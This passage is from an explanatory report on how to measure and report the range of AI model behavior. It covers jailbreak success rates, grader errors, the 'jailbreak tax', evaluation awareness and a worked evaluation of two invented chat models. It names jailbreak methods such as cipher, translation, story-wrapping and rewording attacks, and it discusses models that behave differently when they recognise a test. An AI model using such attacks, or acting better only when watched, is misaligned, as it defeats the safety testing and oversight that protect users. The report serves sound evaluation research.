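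Other findings support the same conclusion. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B readily answered as a human professional when given that role, but said it was a language model when asked directly. After the researchers altered its activations to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Models generally came closer to a country's real answers when asked to predict them than when asked to play someone from that country. Role-play is therefore imperfect evidence of what a model knows about other people's values, and even weaker evidence of its own values.

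The second side is therefore mostly right about personas that come from a prompt. But its argument doesn't cover training, which can change far more than how a model speaks. It also doesn't cover answers that shift because of who seems to be asking.

### Who wants a wide range

Pluralists want AI systems that can serve people with many different values, so they see a narrow range as a defect. Miehling and colleagues designed their index for this purpose. They object to aligning every model with a single average of human preferences, and see steerability as a way for users to get a model that reflects their own outlook. A safety tester may see the same flexibility as a weakness, because whoever writes the system prompt could use it to produce propaganda or give the model a dangerous character.

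Much of this conflict disappears when the tester considers each trait separately. Miehling and colleagues' dimensions include political views, psychopathy, and the belief that the ends justify the means. A pluralist has reason to want a wide range on political views but not on the other two. A model's average steerability over all 32 dimensions is of little use to either side, because it could rise if the model got better at representing conservatives or at playing a psychopath.

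There is real disagreement on contested political questions, and it is partly about who controls the model. Bućan and colleagues point out that an operator can use a system prompt to correct an unwelcome default position, but not to reach a position that the model won't express. For a pluralist, the missing combinations of views are therefore a more serious fault than a default that leans left. System prompts also let an operator give the model a political slant that users can't see.

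It also matters whether the user asked for the change. A user who requests the best conservative case against abortion knows what kind of answer to expect. But if the assistant infers a user's politics and adjusts its answer, the user may take it for an independent opinion, and can't see that another user got a different one. A pluralist can want models to argue for a position on request without wanting them to adjust their answers to a user's inferred politics.

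## How range figures mislead, and what a report must state

A measured range depends not only on the model but also on how many times the tester tried, how often the grader was wrong, and whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Some of these factors make the range look too wide, and others make it look too narrow. A reader who knows which way each one skews the result can often still draw a sound conclusion from an imperfect test.

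### Extremes grow with effort

Suppose a model's scores across prompts follow a bell curve. If one score has probability *p* of staying below some value, then *n* independent scores all stay below it with probability *p*ⁿ. Extra prompts therefore tend to push the highest score up and the lowest score down. The table gives the expected distances in standard deviations.

| Prompts tested | Highest score above the mean | Spread from lowest to highest |
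|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

If a model's score on a political scale has a standard deviation of 8 points, a tester with ten prompts should expect a gap of about 25 points between the highest and lowest scores, and a tester with 1,000 prompts should expect about 52. Neither tester has made a mistake, but if models are tested unequally and then ranked by their extremes, the most thoroughly tested model will tend to look the least stable.

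Testers should give every model the same budget. If the budgets already differ, they can cut the larger one down afterwards, for example by drawing random sets of ten from the 1,000 scores and averaging the spreads. For pass-or-fail results there is an exact formula. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the chance that a random *k* of them include at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

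where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With two successes in 100 attempts, the figure for ten attempts is 19%, which the tester can compare with a model that got only ten.

Published comparisons often don't account for how many answers each attack drew. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack drew 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the second drew a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the gap is poor evidence that the first attack is better.

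Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the grader judged at least one answer harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from repetition. A test of an attack needs a control in which the tester repeats the plain request equally often.

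Changing the budget can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that wraps a request in a layered story with one that repeatedly rewords it. On Vicuna-7B, when the rewording attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When each could draw at most five, the rewording attack's rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

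### Grader mistakes collect at the extremes

False alarms accumulate as the number of attempts grows, which makes the model look worse. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts.

False alarms matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 100 answers in a million are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. The grader is right 99.9% of the time, but only about 8% of the answers it flags are harmful.

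Graders also miss harmful answers, which makes the model look safer. Repeated attempts partly correct this error. If a model gives ten harmful answers to one request, a grader that misses a quarter of harmful answers at random will almost certainly catch at least one. So when a tester counts requests with at least one flagged answer, making more attempts per request reduces the effect of misses but increases the effect of false alarms.

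A grader can be accurate overall but less accurate on the worst answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked their grader against human labels for 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.08 over all answers but 0.20 on those that people had scored above zero. Answers scored at zero are probably easier to grade, and they lower the average error.

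Different graders can also give very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the attack in three ways. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% when another model applied a detailed rubric. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. But the rubric wasn't always the strictest grader. For the story attack, the success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric.

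Comparisons between models need a grader that is equally accurate on both. Let *t* be the share of harmful answers the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. If the true rate is *r*, the expected measured rate is *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*), and therefore

*r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the first system, and *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the second. With these values, the formula recovers 50% for both. The formula applies to rates for single answers, so for a figure like "at least one success in 100", someone must check the individual successes.

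Two checks on the extreme cases catch different mistakes. Running the prompt again shows whether the first result was luck, but a grader that misreads one answer to a prompt may well misread the next. Having an independent grader score the same answers catches these misreadings but doesn't measure how often the prompt works. If the first grader wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 and the second repeats a fifth of those errors, requiring both to agree cuts the chance of at least one false failure in 1,000 attempts from 63% to 18%. People with the right expertise should make the final decision on the few answers that a conclusion depends on. They should also read a random sample of unflagged answers, mixed in with the flagged ones, without knowing which were flagged.

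The second grader should not have been used in the search, because a search favors any prompt that scores high, including one that merely fools the grader. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, the same model guided one of the attacks and graded the results. Guidance linked to Anthropic's wellbeing research grants also recommends calibrating graders against human experts, reporting how well they agree, and considering a scoring model other than the ones under test.

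### Answers that look harmful but don't help

An answer can contain alarming words and no refusal but still be useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Scoring answers by searching for refusal phrases gave scores averaging 0.48 higher than human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order.

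Their own rubric gives an answer the score

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse, with ratings of 0.25 for specific and 0.75 for convincing, scores 0.5. On average, this rubric overstated the human scores by only 0.01. It can't establish that the answer is correct, since a wrong answer may be both specific and convincing.

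Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness by making models refuse questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get around the refusals, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy.

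Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were right. The largest such loss, called the jailbreak tax, was 92% across all the experiments. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or filling the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly.

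They also tested the safety training of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording mathematics problems to be about topics such as bombs. Two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The drop in accuracy had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded, and it was no smaller for larger Llama models.

Ignoring the tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost when an attack gets through, can put attacks in the wrong order. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly when nothing stops it from answering, an attack that gets through 90% of the time with a tax of 80% yields a correct answer 16% of the time. That is less than the 18% from an attack that gets through only 20% of the time with no tax.

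A developer who judges a model's dangerous abilities from jailbroken answers may also underestimate them, which is another reason to remove refusals before testing capabilities.

Later results suggest that excluding useless answers shrinks the range but does not eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Every request received at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but only 50% received a harmful answer by the rubric, and 42% by an informal human reading. When each request was sent only once, all three automatic graders had reported 0%. GAO's investigators also judged the information they obtained to be viable, so the tax is not a reliable safeguard.

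### Missing probabilities and missing distributions

If a tester reports the worst case without its probability, readers may take it for typical behavior. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an attack that teaches the model a letter-substitution cipher. They tried 36 settings on Mistral-7B, each with the same 100 harmful prompts. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the prompts, the average across settings was 16%, and the attack succeeded on every prompt with at least one setting. All three figures are correct, but each is misleading alone. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing them together, along with (best − average) / best, which is 0.80 here and would be 0 if every setting worked equally well.

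The average depends on which settings the tester includes. Six of the 36 averaged 66% and the other 30 averaged 6%, so adding more settings like those 30 would make the attack look weaker without making the model safer. As Maple and colleagues define them, the six most effective settings leave all 26 letters unchanged. The cipher may therefore have contributed little, and measuring its effect would require a control with plain requests.

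The share of prompts broken by at least one setting also includes false alarms, which accumulate as more settings are tried. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly mark about 30% of prompts as broken after 36 tries. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best single setting broke 17% of the prompts and all the settings together broke 43%, so a small grader error rate could account for much of the difference.

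A tail probability depends on its reference distribution. RARETRAP's estimates for one Nemotron model differed nearly 60-fold between two ways of building the prompts. Reporting the probability without the distribution makes it look like a fixed property of the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that some published test sets don't match the behavior they are meant to cover. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included ten in a category for prohibited political activities. Of those ten, only one asked for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A test that includes acceptable prompts counts answers to them as failures, which makes the model look less safe than it is.

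### Scores at 0% or 100%, and prompts that leak

A measure is saturated when nearly every model scores at the same end of the scale, which hides real differences between models. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 13% chance of showing no failures in a test of 200 prompts, and would then look the same as a model that fails a hundred times less often. At the other end, two models can both give a harmful answer to every request within 100 attempts even if one needs two attempts on average and the other needs 20.

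The tester can usually recover the differences between models by changing the budget or the unit of measurement. If every model scores 100% after 100 attempts, their success rates after one attempt may still differ. If every model scores 0%, the tester can use stronger attacks, measure elicitation probabilities directly, or report how much effort the first success took.

Small gaps between scores may be due to chance, even away from the ends of the scale. The AAIMES Network's guide *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that succeeds on 87 may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, the tester can compare them more precisely by counting the questions on which only one succeeded.

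Published test prompts can end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on them may refuse those requests but comply with similar ones, which makes its range look narrower than it is. In capability tests, leaked prompts inflate the score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

The AAIMES Network recommends keeping part of every test set private and comparing a model's scores on the private and published parts. Suppose a model complies with 1% of 500 published requests and 6% of 500 private ones that the same people wrote in the same way. The gap is five points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the 1% figure is probably too low. The network warns that developers can generate new training data from a published sample, so a small private portion offers little protection.

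### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make its measured range too narrow. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses some of the most recent figures, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its automated behavioral audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored how much awareness of the test had influenced the model's behavior. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

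As cheema points out, these figures don't measure the direction or size of the change in behavior. A model might refuse more firmly because it infers that someone is watching, or take more risks because it infers that nothing is real. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the transcripts come from audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

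The unknown effect of test awareness could be large. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts, the model misbehaves in 20, and awareness of the test influenced 430 others. The measured rate is 2%. If awareness always prevents misbehavior, and those 430 situations were otherwise like the rest, the rate without awareness would be 20/570, or 3.5%. But awareness may be most common in the situations most likely to produce misbehavior. In the worst case, the model would have misbehaved in all 430, and the rate would be 450/1,000, or 45%.

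Upper bounds on a model's failure rate are much more vulnerable than lower bounds to differences between its behavior in and out of tests. A harmful answer given during a test still shows that some input can produce it. Finding no failures in 3,000 prompts supports a failure rate below 0.1% only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that uncertainty. A lower bound can also fail if the model misbehaved because it treated the scenario as a game.

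Realistic inputs make a model less likely to suspect a test, and GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as real ones. A tester can also estimate how this awareness affects behavior by running each scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model misbehaves in 1% of runs with the signs and 4% of runs without them, awareness probably suppresses the behavior. Equal rates are reassuring only if the model recognized the test more often when the signs were present.

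### What the report should contain

The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. A report of a range also needs details of the search.

A report should first define what counts as success. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. That covers both people who ask for something harmful and people who ask an innocent question, such as one about the dose of a drug, where a bad answer could hurt them. The two cases need different prompts and graders. The report should also state whether its percentages are of answers or of goals.

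The budget should include the number of attempts, the rule for stopping, and any help from other models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks that draw the same number of answers from the target may use very different amounts of compute, because one makes many calls to a second model that writes the prompts. They also recommend keeping every prompt and answer in order, so others can recalculate the results at a smaller budget.

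Readers also need to know who controlled the test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a good example of this disclosure at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that METR's review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during the publication review.

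Some details should stay private. A full account of successful jailbreaks, for example, would show attackers how to repeat them. The AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs to know the vulnerabilities to fix them. The public version can still describe how the testers made and checked the dataset.

### A worked report

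Suppose a company wants to replace its chat model, Heron 1, with Heron 2, and tests whether the new model helps people commit fraud. Both models and all the figures are invented. The first two columns can be used as a form for other evaluations.

| Item | What to state | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision and the users concerned | Replacing Heron 1 in an English-language chat service |
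| Behavior | Rule for success, severity, unit of counting | Advice specific and correct enough to help defraud someone, in the judgment of two fraud investigators |
| System | Version, settings, system prompt, filters, tools | Release candidate with the service's own settings, system prompt and filter; no tools |
| Inputs allowed | Languages, turns, files, control of the system prompt | English text, up to ten turns, no files |
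| Reference distribution | Source of the randomly drawn prompts | 60,000 conversations drawn at random from October's traffic |
| Budget | Attempts, search method, outside help, expertise | 20,000 attacks on 200 fraud goals, built at random from 40 published techniques |
| Attempts per prompt | Also attempts per goal, if different | One per replayed conversation; 100 per goal, each with a new prompt; 50 more for the best prompt |
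| Grader error | Misses and false alarms on this model's answers | Caught 340 of 400 known harmful answers; wrongly flagged 23 of 19,820 other answers to attacks |
| Test recognition | How often the model identified a test | 6% of replayed conversations, 64% of attacks |
| Not tried | Known gaps | Other languages, attacks that adapt to the answers, fine-tuning, more than 100 attempts per goal |
| Control and withheld details | Funding, access, right to redact, what stays private | Company ran the test; investigators were outside contractors; attack prompts and half the goals withheld |

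On the replayed conversations, the grader flagged 14 of Heron 2's replies, and the investigators confirmed two, a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 replies (95% interval 0.4 to 12). Without the investigators' check, the reported rate would have been seven times as high. The investigators confirmed 11 of Heron 1's replies to the same conversations.

For the attacks, the report gives a curve.

| Attempts per goal | Goals with at least one confirmed success | 95% interval |
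|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 3.6% to 8.4% |
| 100 | 19% | 14% to 25% |

The curve is based on 180 confirmed harmful answers covering 38 goals. Eight goals had 15 answers each, ten had four each, and 20 had only one. Counting the 23 false alarms would have added 19 goals and raised the curve's final value from 19% to 28.5%. The most effective prompt worked in 31 of 50 new attempts, or 62%, with an interval from 48% to 74%. All these figures are probably somewhat low, because the grader missed 15% of the known harmful answers.

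### Which decisions it supports

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking of any evaluation what the testers measured and which claims that supports. The replay measured ordinary use. If the two models were equally safe, 13 confirmed replies would split at least as unevenly as 11 to two only about 2% of the time. This is good evidence that the replacement would reduce help with fraud among the company's existing users. Allowing for missed answers, a service that sends 100,000 replies a day should expect about four of them to be harmful, and possibly as many as 14.

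The attack test can justify holding the model back. If the company had decided in advance that attacks may succeed on no more than 10% of goals within 100 attempts, Heron 2 would fail, because even the lower end of the interval is 14%. Counting the missed answers and trying the untried attacks would raise the estimate, and correcting for test recognition probably would too, so better testing is unlikely to reverse this conclusion.

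If the limit had been 30%, Heron 2 would have passed, but the pass would mean much less than the failure does, because it would cover only people who combine those 40 techniques at random. An attacker who learns from each answer could do better, so the company could not use the pass to claim that the model resists determined criminals.

The curve also helps the company choose safeguards. Suspending an account after ten failed attempts would reduce the share of goals reached from 19% to 6%, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts. The company should first address the eight easiest goals, which attackers reach within ten attempts about 80% of the time, and the prompt that works 62% of the time, which anyone could share, because suspensions would do little against either.

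The report can't support a claim that Heron 2 is safer than a competitor's model with a published attack success rate of 25%, unless the competitor's test used the same goals, attempts and grader. It also gives no basis for launching the service in Spanish, connecting the model to customers' email or publishing its weights.

The most useful addition would be to run the same 20,000 attacks on Heron 1. If Heron 1 helped with 35% of the goals, keeping it would leave users more exposed than releasing the new model, even though the new model failed the 10% limit.
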